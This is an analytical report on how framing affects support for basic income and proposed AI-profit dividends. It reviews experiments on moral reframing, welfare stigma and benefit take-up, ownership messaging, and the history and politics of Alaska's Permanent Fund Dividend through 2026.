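Political parties in Taiwan have not yet taken clear sides on basic income. In *Cultural theory and policy framing in attitudes toward universal basic income*, Yen and Liu used this to study what shapes people's opinions when parties don't. They drew on cultural theory, which holds that people interpret politics through fairly stable beliefs about authority and what individuals owe the group. For example, a person who values individual choice may associate the security of a basic income with dependence, while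 someone who values equality may associate it with solidarity. In their 2026 survey experiment, a description that raised support among people with one worldview could have little effect on people with another, or even lower their support.

If this holds elsewhere, an average effect near zero can hide gains in some groups and losses in others. A campaign could still benefit by giving each group the argument that suits it, but only if the groups didn't hear each other's arguments, as they would in a national debate.

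In *Does informing citizens about the non-meritocratic nature of inequality bolster support* (2023), Lindner, Mijs and colleagues gave some members of a representative sample of 1,630 Dutch adults facts about inequality that people can't control, covering either gaps in wealth or the barriers that ethnic minorities face. Those who read the facts became more worried about inequality and more supportive of redistribution in general, but no more supportive of a basic income. This result didn't vary with income or worldview.

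The inheritance argument could fail in the same way. People convinced by it that AI profits are largely unearned may support taxing those profits but still oppose dividing the revenue equally.

### Candidates who talk about tradition

Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, tested how moral language affects support for a politician. They created a fictional Democratic candidate for president in 2020, Scott Miller, whose platform included public works jobs, a higher minimum wage and paid parental leave. Some participants read a speech in which Miller spoke of "economic justice, fairness, and compassion". Others read one in which he praised hard work, loyalty to the country and "the freedom to forge your own path", and called it patriotic to put American families ahead of big donors.

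In a Mechanical Turk sample of 2,443 people, conservatives who read the patriotic speech rated Miller 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than conservatives who read the one about justice. In a second experiment, on a nationally representative sample of about 1,700, the difference was 10 points. Across all participants, the difference was 5 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, because it was smaller among moderates and not significant among liberals. The most liberal participants slightly preferred the speech about justice.

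The second experiment is the best evidence that moral reframing works outside convenience samples. The reframing worked even though participants knew Miller was a Democrat, so a party label evidently doesn't rule out persuasion. But participants were rating a person, and Voelkel and colleagues acknowledge that conservatives may have liked Miller more because he seemed a less loyal Democrat. A patriotic speech can't help an AI payment in quite that way, because a policy has no party loyalty to doubt.

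Miller's speech would also be awkward to adapt because it praised hard work, and his policies mostly helped people who had jobs. A universal payment also goes to people who don't work, which is what conservatives in the September 2021 experiment complained about. The line about freedom would be easier to borrow.

Voelkel and colleagues also counted moral words in presidential debates since 2000 and found that progressive candidates use fewer words about loyalty, authority and sanctity than conservatives do. They name Bernie Sanders's 2016 primary campaign as an exception. Sanders's case for an AI fund relies more on theft and fairness, the kind of language that did not increase conservatives' support for Miller.

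### How much would survive a campaign

In nearly all of these experiments, people read a text and answered questions about it minutes later. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes. Those effects were small in more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames, and the effects on behavior were negligible.

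As a rough calculation, suppose 16% of conservatives support a basic income, as the Pew figure implies, and the freedom narrative shifts everyone's opinion by the 0.36 standard deviations that Thomas and colleagues found. Support among conservatives would rise to about 26%. If competing arguments cut the effect to 0.15, it would reach only about 20%. Conservatives are about a third of American voters, so support in the whole electorate would then rise by a little over one percentage point. The 0.15 is a guess, but the general size of the gain is probably right, and one point rarely decides whether a program passes.

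Effects also fade. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how opinions change when people receive messages at different times. According to The Journalist's Resource, they advise campaigns to communicate early to shape first impressions, often to compete with the other side, and late because earlier messages wear off. How long an effect lasts depends on how prominent the issue already is, the time between messages and the mix of arguments people hear. But in one experiment, news stories about the pandemic still affected people's confidence in basic income 15 to 21 days later.

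AI payments have been in the news since the spring of 2026, so people are already forming first impressions of them. Once an issue becomes a party fight, framing may mostly activate people's existing loyalties. *Framing Effects* summarizes a 2015 study by Bechtel and colleagues, who ran a survey experiment in Switzerland during a heated referendum on immigration. Arguments and party cues moved voters further toward the position they already held, whichever side the arguments supported. For now, AI payments are less tied to one party than basic income is, because Sanders and members of the Trump administration both want the public to own AI stock. That could change quickly if Congress voted on a plan along party lines.

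A campaign also needs supporters who will repeat its message. According to PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, liberals were much less willing to post a message supporting abortion rights on grounds of family, social order and purity than one based on rights and avoiding harm. In another experiment, 73% of American liberals chose a conservative-sounding environmental message to persuade conservatives, but participants felt the ordinary message was truer to who they were. Liberals who want an AI dividend might be similarly reluctant to call it a way to get the government out of people's lives, particularly if the plan put the government on the boards of AI companies.

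## Do recipients feel less shame when a payment is described differently?

Shame may keep people from applying for payments. As many as half of the Americans who qualify for government benefit programs don't take part in them, according to Lasky-Fink et al. Their January 2026 paper combines four studies of 11,164 people to measure how much stigma contributes to this.

An AI payment to everyone would make every voter a recipient. People would then have to decide how they felt about taking the money, which the basic income experiments did not measure.

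### Four kinds of stigma

Lasky-Fink et al. adapted 49 statements from earlier research and, after two surveys of 2,788 people in total, kept the 15 that best captured four kinds of stigma. Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale. These examples use food stamps (SNAP), but the researchers can insert the name of any program.

| Kind of stigma | What it measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
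| Societal | Low opinions of recipients in general | "Most people who receive SNAP waste money when they have it." |
| Internalized | The shame a person would feel as a recipient | "I would be ashamed if I received SNAP." |
| General anticipated | The contempt a recipient expects from other people | "Other people would look down on me if they knew I received SNAP." |
| Anticipated treatment | The treatment a person expects when applying for the benefit or using it | "I would be treated poorly when applying for SNAP." |

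A new description could change how recipients feel about a payment without changing what other people think of them. Calling it a "dividend", for example, might make a woman less ashamed to cash it while her neighbors still think that recipients waste money.

### Does shame stop people from applying?

In December 2024, researchers randomly assigned 4,376 people to read a short description of either Social Security or one of six means-tested programs and answer the stigma questions about it. The means-tested programs scored between 0.31 and 0.74 standard deviations higher on stigma than Social Security. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read about a means-tested program reported more stigma than about 62% to 77% of the people who read about Social Security, depending on the program.

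Participants were randomly assigned to read about one program or the other, so the programs themselves must have caused the difference. But Social Security differs from food stamps in much more than its name. It has no income limit, most of its recipients are old, and they or their spouses paid into it for years. An AI payment to everyone would also have no income limit, but recipients would not have paid into it, so it might carry more shame than a Social Security check.

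Stigma also varied a lot among the means-tested programs. Internalized stigma was 0.47 standard deviations higher for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the cash program many Americans call welfare, than for Medicaid, which pays for health care. The gap between conservatives and liberals was slightly smaller, at 0.42 standard deviations.

Low-income respondents who expected to feel more shame were less willing to apply for the program. Each additional standard deviation of this internalized stigma went with an 18.8-point drop in the percentage who would apply. Societal stigma, meaning a low opinion of recipients, had a weaker link, with a drop of 12.3 points.

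These links are correlations. Shame may deter people from applying, but people who would never apply for other reasons may also justify that choice by calling the program shameful. People who already received government assistance reported 0.37 standard deviations less internalized stigma than others, perhaps because people who feel less shame are quicker to apply, or because shame fades as people use benefits. The researchers adjusted for income, ideology and current use of benefits, but this can't establish which came first. Respondents were also predicting what they would do, not filling in an application.

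### Why a tax refund can feel different from welfare

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) gives money to low- and moderate-income workers through the tax system, usually as part of a yearly refund. It is means-tested, but it embarrasses people less than welfare does. The sociologist Jennifer Sykes and colleagues interviewed 115 low-wage recipients for a 2015 article, *Dignity and Dreams*. Recipients saw the credit as a fair reward for their work. They felt entitled to spend a little of it on treats for their families, and it made them feel included as citizens.

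Women who sought other public assistance have described a much worse experience. *Beyond Sticks and Stones*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, draws on interviews with 40 Black and Pacific Islander women in California who had done so. The women said they kept hearing from relatives, teachers, coworkers and social media that using assistance was a moral failing. Many felt ashamed and hid it, though several rejected the idea that needing help made them worth less.

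Interviews like these can show what money means to people, but they can't isolate what gives it that meaning. The EITC differs from welfare in more than the word "refund". Recipients have to work to get the credit, it arrives with money that employers withheld from their pay, and they deal with a tax preparer instead of a caseworker. The government could deliver an AI payment as part of a tax refund, but a payment without a work requirement couldn't feel like a reward for work. Its recipients would need another reason to feel entitled to it, such as part-ownership.

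### Which rules make a program more shameful?

Lasky-Fink et al. ran a conjoint experiment with 4,000 people in February 2025 to find out which features of a program cause stigma. Each person compared four pairs of invented programs whose features varied at random. For each pair, they picked the program they would be more ashamed to take part in, or said there was no difference. They also answered similar questions about the other three kinds of stigma.

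The table compares the main results with the example of a $150 AI payment.

| Feature | Effect on stigma in the experiment | The $150 AI payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit | For a family of three, a limit of $58,000 lowered stigma by 3.9 to 4.9 points compared with a limit of $10,000 | No limit |
| Form of help | Shame was 1.9 points lower for goods or services, and 1.3 points lower for restricted cash, than for unrestricted cash | Unrestricted cash |
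| Duration | Shame was lower when benefits lasted up to six months than up to five years | No end date |
| Purpose | Stigma was lower for help with health care or housing than with "general expenses" | General expenses |
| Requirements | Heavier requirements lowered shame by 3.7 points among conservatives and raised it by 3.2 points among liberals | Almost none |

The points measure changes in how often people picked a program as the more stigmatized of the two, not how strongly anyone would feel the stigma. Because the features varied at random, we can conclude that they caused these changes.

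Paying everyone should reduce the shame of receiving an AI payment, as supporters of universal payments argue. But the payment would also be unrestricted cash for general expenses, with no end date, and each of those features raised stigma. Cash may be awkward even outside government, since *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash* (Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki) links shame with accepting money instead of food from a charity.

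The income limit had at least twice as large an effect as cash, which is a reason to expect that paying everyone would reduce stigma on balance. But the experiment did not include a universal payment. Its limit was $58,000 for a family of three, and removing the limit altogether could have a larger or smaller effect than raising it.

Observational evidence also favors universal payments. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2022) found that people who received a benefit were less likely to conceal it in surveys when more of the people around them received it too. The researchers did not assign anyone to a neighborhood, but they considered other explanations and ruled them out. They conclude that stigma falls when more peers take part and when taking part is harder to see. An AI payment that everyone received might therefore carry less stigma.

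That advantage depends on rich people taking the money. Thomas Paine expected many of them to leave their payments uncollected, and billionaires today might make a show of giving theirs away. If most well-off people did the same, accepting the payment could become a sign of need again.

Rules that reassure voters may also differ from rules that suit recipients. For *Does Administrative Burden Influence Public Support for Government Programs* (2019), Keiser and Miller described Temporary Assistance for Needy Families to about 1,234 people online in April 2018. Some also read about the application process, which involved either a form and an interview or much heavier demands, including a drug test. Both versions improved opinions of the program and its recipients, mainly among Republicans. Supporters of a payment that everyone receives automatically couldn't point to any screening, so they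 would have to convince the same voters that none is needed.

### Changing only the message

Even when a government can't change a program's rules, it can easily change the wording of the letters it sends recipients. In several experiments, researchers kept the benefit the same and varied what they told recipients about it.

In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020), Thomas, Otis and colleagues studied 565 residents of low-income settlements in Nairobi who received a small, one-time, unconditional cash payment. The researchers randomly varied the payment's stated purpose. Some recipients heard that the organization making the payment wanted to relieve poverty and help them meet basic needs. Others heard that it wanted to help individuals reach their goals and become financially independent. A third group heard that it wanted to help people support those they cared about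 and grow with their community.

Recipients then chose between business-skills videos and entertainment videos. Both empowerment messages raised their confidence in their own abilities compared with the message about poverty. Only the message about community clearly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos. The messages did not significantly change how much recipients saved, according to an early summary by Thomas and colleagues.

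This is good evidence that a description can reduce the shame people feel about receiving the same money, but weaker evidence for any particular label on an AI payment. The money came from an aid organization, the researchers measured reactions right away, and the messages changed the organization's stated aims and its expectations of the recipients as well as the words. The message that worked best in Nairobi might also work less well in a country where people put more emphasis on individual success. Thomas and colleagues dealt with that problem cheaply by asking local people which message would work best. Those predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments did, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

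Stanford News (2020) reported that when 1,400 potential donors heard the same messages, the kinder wording didn't affect how much they were willing to give. Taxpayers may react differently, since they can't choose whether to contribute.

American cities ran a similar test during the pandemic, when they had federal money for overdue rent but struggled to reach the people who needed it. For *Improving delivery of the social safety net*, Lasky-Fink and Linos worked with officials in Austin and Denver to make the invitations less shaming. The new wording told renters that falling behind wasn't their fault and that the program would help eligible residents get the assistance they deserved.

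The city of Austin emailed the plain version to 27,272 residents and the new version to another 27,272. Of those who got the new version, 2.7% clicked through to the application page, compared with 2.0% of the others. The emails couldn't show whether anyone applied, so the Denver experiment followed households through to their applications.

| Denver households | Requested an application | Submitted an application |
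|---|---|---|
| No postcard | 0.9% | 0.53% |
| Postcard with information only | 1.4% | 0.66% |
| Postcard with information and less shaming language | 1.6% | 0.73% |

The less shaming postcard did better than the plain one on both measures, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results come from the longer account in Lasky-Fink (2023), in *Essays on Participation in the Social Safety Net*. Sending any postcard had a larger effect than changing its tone.

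A follow-up online experiment with 622 low-income people measured shame directly. The new wording reduced internalized stigma by 0.3 points, from about 4.3 on a seven-point scale. The contempt people expected from others fell by less, and that drop could have been due to chance. In another online experiment, people found the new postcard slightly less credible than the plain one, possibly because officials who tell everyone they deserve a payment sound as if they are selling something.

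Lasky-Fink also tested gentler wording with 275,977 California college students who probably qualified for food benefits. Simplifying the message raised the application rate by 0.2 percentage points. Adding language to reduce the psychological burden of applying did not raise it further.

A study of the EITC found a similar result. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to mail new notices to 35,050 Californians who had filed taxes but failed to claim the credit, even after a reminder. Of those sent a simple notice, 23% claimed. Adding a headline that presented the money as earned ("You may have earned a refund due to your many hours of employment") had no significant effect. A headline meant to make claiming look normal ("Usually, four out of every five people claim their refund")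 lowered the response by 4.2 percentage points.

More basic changes to the notice had larger effects in the same experiment. A longer, denser notice reduced the response by 6.1 points, while printing the maximum benefit in the headline raised it by 7.7 points.

The headlines may have failed because people felt little shame to begin with. In Bhargava and Manoli's surveys, low-income people didn't consider the EITC very stigmatizing. Rental assistance carries much more stigma, and gentler wording did reduce the shame of receiving it. A better description may therefore help most with programs that already embarrass people, and an AI payment doesn't have a reputation yet.

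None of these messages changed the program's name, but the economist Diane Schanzenbach tested a new name for food stamps in a 2009 experiment that Lasky-Fink describes. People were about 30% more likely to want to learn about the program when she called it a "benefit transfer". Nobody knows whether more of them went on to receive benefits, or whether the new name worked by reducing stigma.

### Money that "belongs to you"

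Supporters of an AI dividend want recipients to feel that they are collecting their own money. De La Rosa, Sharma and colleagues tested that idea on existing benefits in *Psychological ownership interventions increase interest in claiming government benefits* (2021). They reasoned that applying for help is unpleasant because it feels like asking for a favor, and that people would mind less if they thought the money was already theirs.

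The nonprofit Code for America sent emails and texts to people who probably qualified for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Some messages said they might be eligible for a credit, while others said they had a benefit that belonged to them, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The messages reached 9,828 people. Of those told that the benefit belonged to them, 29.9% visited the website, compared with 15.5% of the rest. For messages about pandemic stimulus checks, which reached 41,096 people, the figures were 17.5% and 14.0%.

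An online experiment with 810 people examined why the ownership message increased interest. People who read it were about a quarter of a standard deviation less uncomfortable asking for help, which accounted for part of their greater interest. The message did not change how much social stigma people perceived. The rental postcards had a similar pattern, with less shame but no clear change in what people expected others to think.

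De La Rosa and colleagues suggest renaming benefit programs to emphasize ownership. Their findings are encouraging and are the closest thing to a test of the word "dividend" on recipients, but they concern visits to a website, which is very different from receiving money.

*Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that measured whether people completed their claims. The experiments covered 542,804 low-income households or individuals in California who could claim stimulus checks or the Child Tax Credit, mostly by filing a tax return. In two of them, some people read that the credits belonged to them and others read that claiming had become simpler. People who got the ownership email were 0.15 percentage points less likely to file than those who got the simplicity email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People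 who got the ownership text message were 0.05 percentage points more likely to file through the program's website, a statistically significant but tiny difference, and state tax filing did not differ significantly.

The two sets of results can both be right, because De La Rosa and colleagues compared ownership wording with a bland message, while Linos and colleagues compared it with another message meant to persuade. Ownership wording may well work better than bland wording but no better than telling people that the form is short. It may also bring people to a website without helping them finish the paperwork. Either way, the large gains in clicks did not carry over into receiving money.

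An AI payment would also rely on a more contested claim of ownership. A worker who qualifies for the EITC is legally entitled to a specific amount. Someone who doubts that the public owns any part of AI companies might read "this money belongs to you" as a slogan, at least until Congress gave people a legal right to the payment.

If the payment arrived automatically, few people would have to overcome shame to get it, so the description would mostly affect how they felt. But automatic payments can miss people. The government sent stimulus checks automatically to those who had recently filed taxes. Earlier research that Linos and colleagues cite estimated that about a quarter of Californians on food or cash assistance risked missing both the checks and the expanded Child Tax Credit because they hadn't filed. These were some of the state's poorest households, and an AI payment sent through the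 same system could miss them too, even if the law promised it to everyone.

Reaching them would require messages, and sending a message seems to matter more than how it is framed. In the email experiment, people who received either version were 1.9 percentage points more likely to file within a week than people who received no email, at a cost of about 15 cents per extra return.

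## Has the dividend name protected payments in Alaska?

Alaska's yearly dividend, paid to residents since 1982, is the longest real-world test of the name that many supporters want for AI payments. The dividend is still popular, but the state no longer pays the full amount set by the formula in state law. In October 2026, nearly 600,000 Alaskans began receiving $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The formula would have paid each of them roughly $3,900, according to *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), a column by a campaigner for full dividends.

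### How oil becomes a check

Alaska's state government owns the land that holds its largest oil fields, so companies that pump oil there pay it a royalty, or a share of the oil's value. If a barrel is worth $80 at the well and the royalty is one-eighth, the state collects $10. Its constitution requires it to put at least a quarter of that, $2.50, into the Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976. Goldsmith (2010), an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimates in the case study *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* that these deposits save only about a tenth of the state's oil revenue, because Alaska also taxes the companies and the deposit requirement doesn't apply to those taxes.

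The fund invests the money in stocks, real estate and other assets. The legislature can't spend the deposits, but it can spend the earnings on anything.

Under a 1982 law, the Alaska Department of Revenue adds up the fund's realized earnings from the previous five years and multiplies the total by 21%, which gives slightly more than one year's average. Half of the result goes to dividends, in equal shares. If the fund earned an average of $4.5 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive about $3,900.

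Averaging over five years softens the effect of a bad year in the stock market, but the payments have still varied a lot. They fell to $331 in 1984 and reached $2,072 in 2015. Recipients can be any age, but they must apply every year, have lived in Alaska for at least a year and intend to stay.

### Hammond's shareholders

Jay Hammond, the Republican governor who proposed the dividend, had been a commercial fisherman in a small village. He had seen most of the money from a public resource, fish, go to people outside the state. When oil prices jumped in 1979, the state's new spending mostly helped particular groups, such as government workers, the construction industry, and students and fishermen who got low-interest loans. Hammond wanted a payment that would reach everyone, and he hoped recipients would defend the fund against politicians.

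He took the comparison with a company literally. Under his plan, "Alaska, Inc.", each adult would receive one share for every year of residence, and each share would pay $50 a year. In the first year, someone who had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959 would have received $1,050, while a newcomer would have received $50.

Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The state had argued that longtime residents deserved more because they had contributed more. The Court answered that a state could not divide its citizens that way, and warned that the same reasoning could let states set taxes or college tuition by length of residence.

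The legislature quickly passed a replacement that paid every resident the same amount, including children. Equal payment, now one of the dividend's most popular features, came from a lawsuit that challenged the governor's idea of ownership.

The name "dividend" did not win over officials at first. Many legislators wanted to spend the money on roads, harbors and power plants, and feared that residents would stop working or waste it on alcohol and trips to Hawaii. In February 1983, a few months after the first checks, the new governor's administration supported abolishing the program, according to *Analysis of SSHB 85* (Wright, 1983).

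The name also did not settle how the federal government would treat the money. The court decision *Beattie Through Beattie v. United States* recounts that the Internal Revenue Service told Alaska in 1981 that the payments were taxable income, not gifts. Some federal aid programs also count the dividend as income, so a poor family can lose benefits in the month the dividend arrives. Alaska compensates those families with a separate payment. A national AI dividend would create the same problem unless Congress told aid programs to ignore it.

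### The formula loses its force

By 2010, the dividend was the most popular program in state government. Goldsmith wrote that no legislator would propose a change that reduced it, for fear of losing the next election.

An advisory vote in September 1999 provided good evidence for this view. The state asked voters whether to use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% said no. A ballot statement in the files of the Alaska Legislature, apparently from that campaign, called the proposal a "Permanent Fund Dividend INCOME Tax". It asked voters whether they trusted the government to spend $500 of their dividend better than they would.

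After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker, an independent, vetoed more than half of the money for dividends in 2016. Each resident received $1,022 instead of $2,052, according to the Basic Income Earth Network. State Senator Bill Wielechowski sued to restore the rest. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects the fund's deposits but not the dividend, which has to compete for money each year like any other state program.

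An owner's dividend therefore has about as much legal protection as Social Security, which Congress can cut, as it did with Ephram Nestor's benefits. Company shareholders usually can't force a board to pay a dividend either, but they can sell their stock, whereas Alaskans can't sell their share of the fund and lose it when they move away.

A 2018 law lets the legislature withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year to pay for both dividends and government services. Lawmakers never repealed the 1982 dividend formula, but they now ignore it and choose an amount each year. In 2024 they put a quarter of the withdrawal toward dividends, or roughly $1,360 per person, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). In 2021, Alaskans faced the prospect of $525 checks instead of about $1,100 after a vote to use the state's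 savings failed in the House, according to the Juneau Empire.

Voters did object to the cuts. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay full dividends. But the state has not followed the formula in any year since. Even the record $3,284 payment of 2022, which included money for energy costs, was less than the formula amount. The 2026 dividend is $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, but prices have more than tripled since then.

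### Schools or checks

The Permanent Fund now pays for much of the state government. It was worth $91.9 billion in 2026, or about $150,000 for each dividend recipient. It sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs about $600 million, or roughly a sixth of that $3.8 billion, while the dividend set by the formula would use about 60%.

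Dunleavy asked lawmakers to follow the formula in 2026. The budget that reached the House floor in April included a dividend of roughly $3,800, which depended on a three-quarters vote to take nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. Three Republicans from the minority joined the mostly Democratic majority to block this plan, and the House approved $1,500 instead, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The Senate voted 17–3 for $1,000 plus a $150 energy rebate (Brooks, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers kept the $1,000 and raised the rebate to $200.

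The war with Iran had pushed the price of Alaskan oil from an average of $67 a barrel to more than $100, giving the state hundreds of millions of dollars it hadn't expected. Republican Representative Will Stapp said the state was "absolutely swimming in money" and should have paid larger dividends. Andy Josephson, a Democrat who managed the budget in the House, defended spending most of the money on schools, disaster relief, public safety and help with fuel costs. The House passed the compromise 21–19, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

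The budget included up to $144 million in extra money for schools, and $115 million of it depended on oil prices staying high. In September the state announced that schools would get the $115 million (Corinne Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*). The full $144 million would have added about $240 to each dividend.

Critics of large dividends say they leave less money for public services such as teachers' salaries, and Alaska has neither a state income tax nor a state sales tax to make up the difference. A University of Alaska paper, *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Program*, also reports a concern that the dividend will keep the fund from serving its main purpose of supporting the economy once the oil runs out.

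Defenders reply that a smaller dividend is a tax. Keithley estimates that Alaskans received about $1.8 billion less in 2026 than they would have under the formula. He quotes Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, who has called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A family of four lost about $10,800 before federal tax, which is 27% of income for a family earning $40,000 and about 1% for a family earning $1 million. Critics can answer that poorer families also depend more on public schools and state health programs, so the comparison has to include what the government did with the money.

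Defenders also deny that the dividend is welfare or socialism. Hammond argued that socialism takes money from a few people and spends it on what the government thinks is best for everyone, whereas the dividend came from wealth that already belonged to everyone and let each person decide how to spend it. Keithley's November column, *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026), compared the dividend to the investment income that richer families already have. Nationally, the highest-earning fifth of households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income in 2024, while the middle fifth averaged about $1,300.

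Describing the payment as an owner's dividend gives its defenders a stronger argument than calling it a benefit would. They can say that a cut keeps money that belongs to Alaskans, rather than just making the state less generous. They can make this argument only because Alaskans accept that they own the fund, and it has not been strong enough to restore the formula.

### The charge of "free money"

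A 2022 study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect of Alaska's dividend on the share of people with jobs, although opponents of cash payments expect people who receive money for nothing to work less. The study compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job trends had resembled Alaska's before the dividend began. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend may have reduced some people's interest in working while creating jobs for others, because recipients spent much of it locally. Payments of $1,000 or $2,000 a year are weak evidence of how much people would work if they received enough to live on.

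The dividend also reduces poverty, although Hammond did not design it for that purpose. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend lowered the number of Alaskans below the federal poverty line by 20% to 40%. The dividend cut the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, about 15% of the state's children would live in poor families, instead of 10%. These effects have weakened somewhat since 2000 because dividends have not kept up with inflation.

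Nearly everyone gets the dividend, so taking it should carry little shame, though direct evidence is missing. As of 2010, according to Goldsmith, nobody had studied how the dividend affected recipients' sense of self-worth. But Alaskans don't seem to hide it. A public radio article, *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026), passes on an Anchorage financial adviser's suggestion to save a third of the check, spend a third and splurge with the rest, which is advice a public radio station would be unlikely to give about food stamps.

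### What Alaskans told pollsters

In the most detailed poll on the dividend, Harstad Strategic Research interviewed 1,004 Alaska voters by telephone between March 22 and April 2, 2017. The Economic Security Project, which supports cash payments, commissioned the poll with backing from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. The pollsters interviewed additional low-income people and Alaska Natives, whom surveys often miss.

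The table gives the main results from the Economic Security Project's *Alaska Statewide Voter Telephone Survey* (2017). Some questions went to only half the sample.

| Question | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should every full-time resident get the dividend? | 985 | 90% in favor, 72% strongly |
| Should children get it? | 985 | 93% in favor, 79% strongly |
| Should people who have lived in Alaska for a year and a half get it? | 985 | 71% in favor, 42% strongly |
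| Should millionaires and multimillionaires get it? | 985 | 74% in favor, 50% strongly |
| Are residents, "as owners" of the fund, entitled to equal shares of its earnings? | 503 | 84% agree |
| If money runs short, should the state keep the dividend and collect income taxes, or end it and not collect them? | 1,004 | 55% keep it, 31% end it |
| Should the state pay for services with a state tax or with part of the fund? | 511 | 58% tax, 27% fund |

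BIEN's summary of the survey reported that 72% of Alaskans supported paying all residents and only 50% supported paying millionaires, and suggested that the gap might be a framing effect. Those figures leave out everyone who was mildly in favor. With them included, support was 90% and 74%, a smaller gap that still fits BIEN's suggestion. At least 16% of respondents favored paying every full-time resident but did not favor paying the millionaires among them, even though the question about millionaires described the same rule and only drew attention to its least sympathetic beneficiaries.

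Alaskans were slightly less supportive of paying newcomers than of paying millionaires. Hammond's original plan would have paid newcomers the least, and a quarter of Alaskans still seem to feel that they deserve less.

Republicans were more willing than Democrats to pay the dividend to millionaires (83% to 65%) but less willing to accept an income tax to save it (48% to 62%). When pollsters asked people to choose between halving the dividend and taxing the incomes of households earning more than $100,000, 51% of Republicans chose to halve it. Republican legislators who want larger checks have looked mostly to the state's savings because many of their voters would rather lose part of the dividend than fund it with an income tax.

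Support for the dividend doesn't mean support for protecting its full amount. AARP's *Alaska Statewide Public Opinion Survey* (2021), conducted that March, asked 428 AARP members in Alaska, all aged 50 or older, about the state budget. Only 32% would end the dividend to avoid a state sales or income tax, and 65% opposed this. But 56% would cap the amount, and members ranked a cap ahead of service cuts among five ways to balance the budget. Members with household incomes under $60,000 were more likely to oppose a cap. AARP's members are older than most Alaskans, but their answers resemble what legislators have done since 2016, which is to keep the dividend but reduce it.

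### What changed after 1984

The comparison with 1984 is the best available test of whether the name made the dividend popular. In *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Program* (1984), Knapp, Goldsmith and colleagues surveyed Alaskans about the dividend soon after it began. Only 29% would have raised income taxes to keep it, according to the Economic Security Project's *What a New Survey from Alaska Can Teach Us about Public Support* (2017). The same report gives 64% for 2017, which matches the 55% in the table if the 14% who were undecided are left out.

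The program had the same name in both years. If the name alone made people value the payment above lower taxes, it should have done so in 1984.

The draft questionnaire for the Economic Security Project survey helps show what did change. It prints older results, undated but probably from the 1984 survey, next to six of the statements that pollsters read out in 2017. The last row of the table shows the tax question.

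| Statement | Earlier | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| As owners of the fund, residents are entitled to an equal share of its earnings | 78% | 84% |
| Giving residents money directly is better than letting the legislature decide how to spend it | 75% | 75% |
| The dividend is the best use of the money | 60% | 68% |
| Many people have wasted much of their checks on things like liquor or drugs | 45% | 43% |
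| How people spent their checks should not decide whether the program continues | 87% | 87% |
| Dividends are an important source of income for people in my community | 48% | 79% |
| Would keep the dividend and pay income tax | 29% | 64% |

In the first of two surveys taken 33 years apart, most Alaskans already thought of themselves as owners, but most would still have given up the dividend to avoid a tax. By the second survey, willingness to pay tax for the dividend had risen by 35 points, while belief in ownership had risen by only six. The share who saw the dividend as an important source of income in their community had risen by 31 points. This suggests that people came to value the dividend because they and their neighbors had come to rely on it. Both trends could have other causes, though, and two surveys can't show that one led to the other.

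Alaskans had decades to get used to the payments. In 1984 the payment was $331, and only a third of Alaskans thought it very likely to continue. By 2017 they had received a check every fall for 35 years, including one for $2,072 two years earlier. Goldsmith describes the change as a shift from a temporary distribution in good times to a "personal and permanent entitlement". This shift counts against choosing the word "dividend" because it sounds less like an entitlement. *Alaska Public Policy Issues* (2019) tested, in a poll, the criticism that the dividend had turned into an entitlement program.

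### Other reasons the dividend survived

The yearly check is easier to notice than most public spending. It arrives for nearly everyone at about the same time, and stores compete for it with sales. A resident who loses $1,000 of it knows immediately, while a resident whose state spends $1,000 less on road maintenance may never find out. This visibility would protect a payment under almost any name, and it explains why cutting a dividend hurts politicians more than trimming a service. But it protects the check's existence better than its size, because few people can work out what the formula would have paid.

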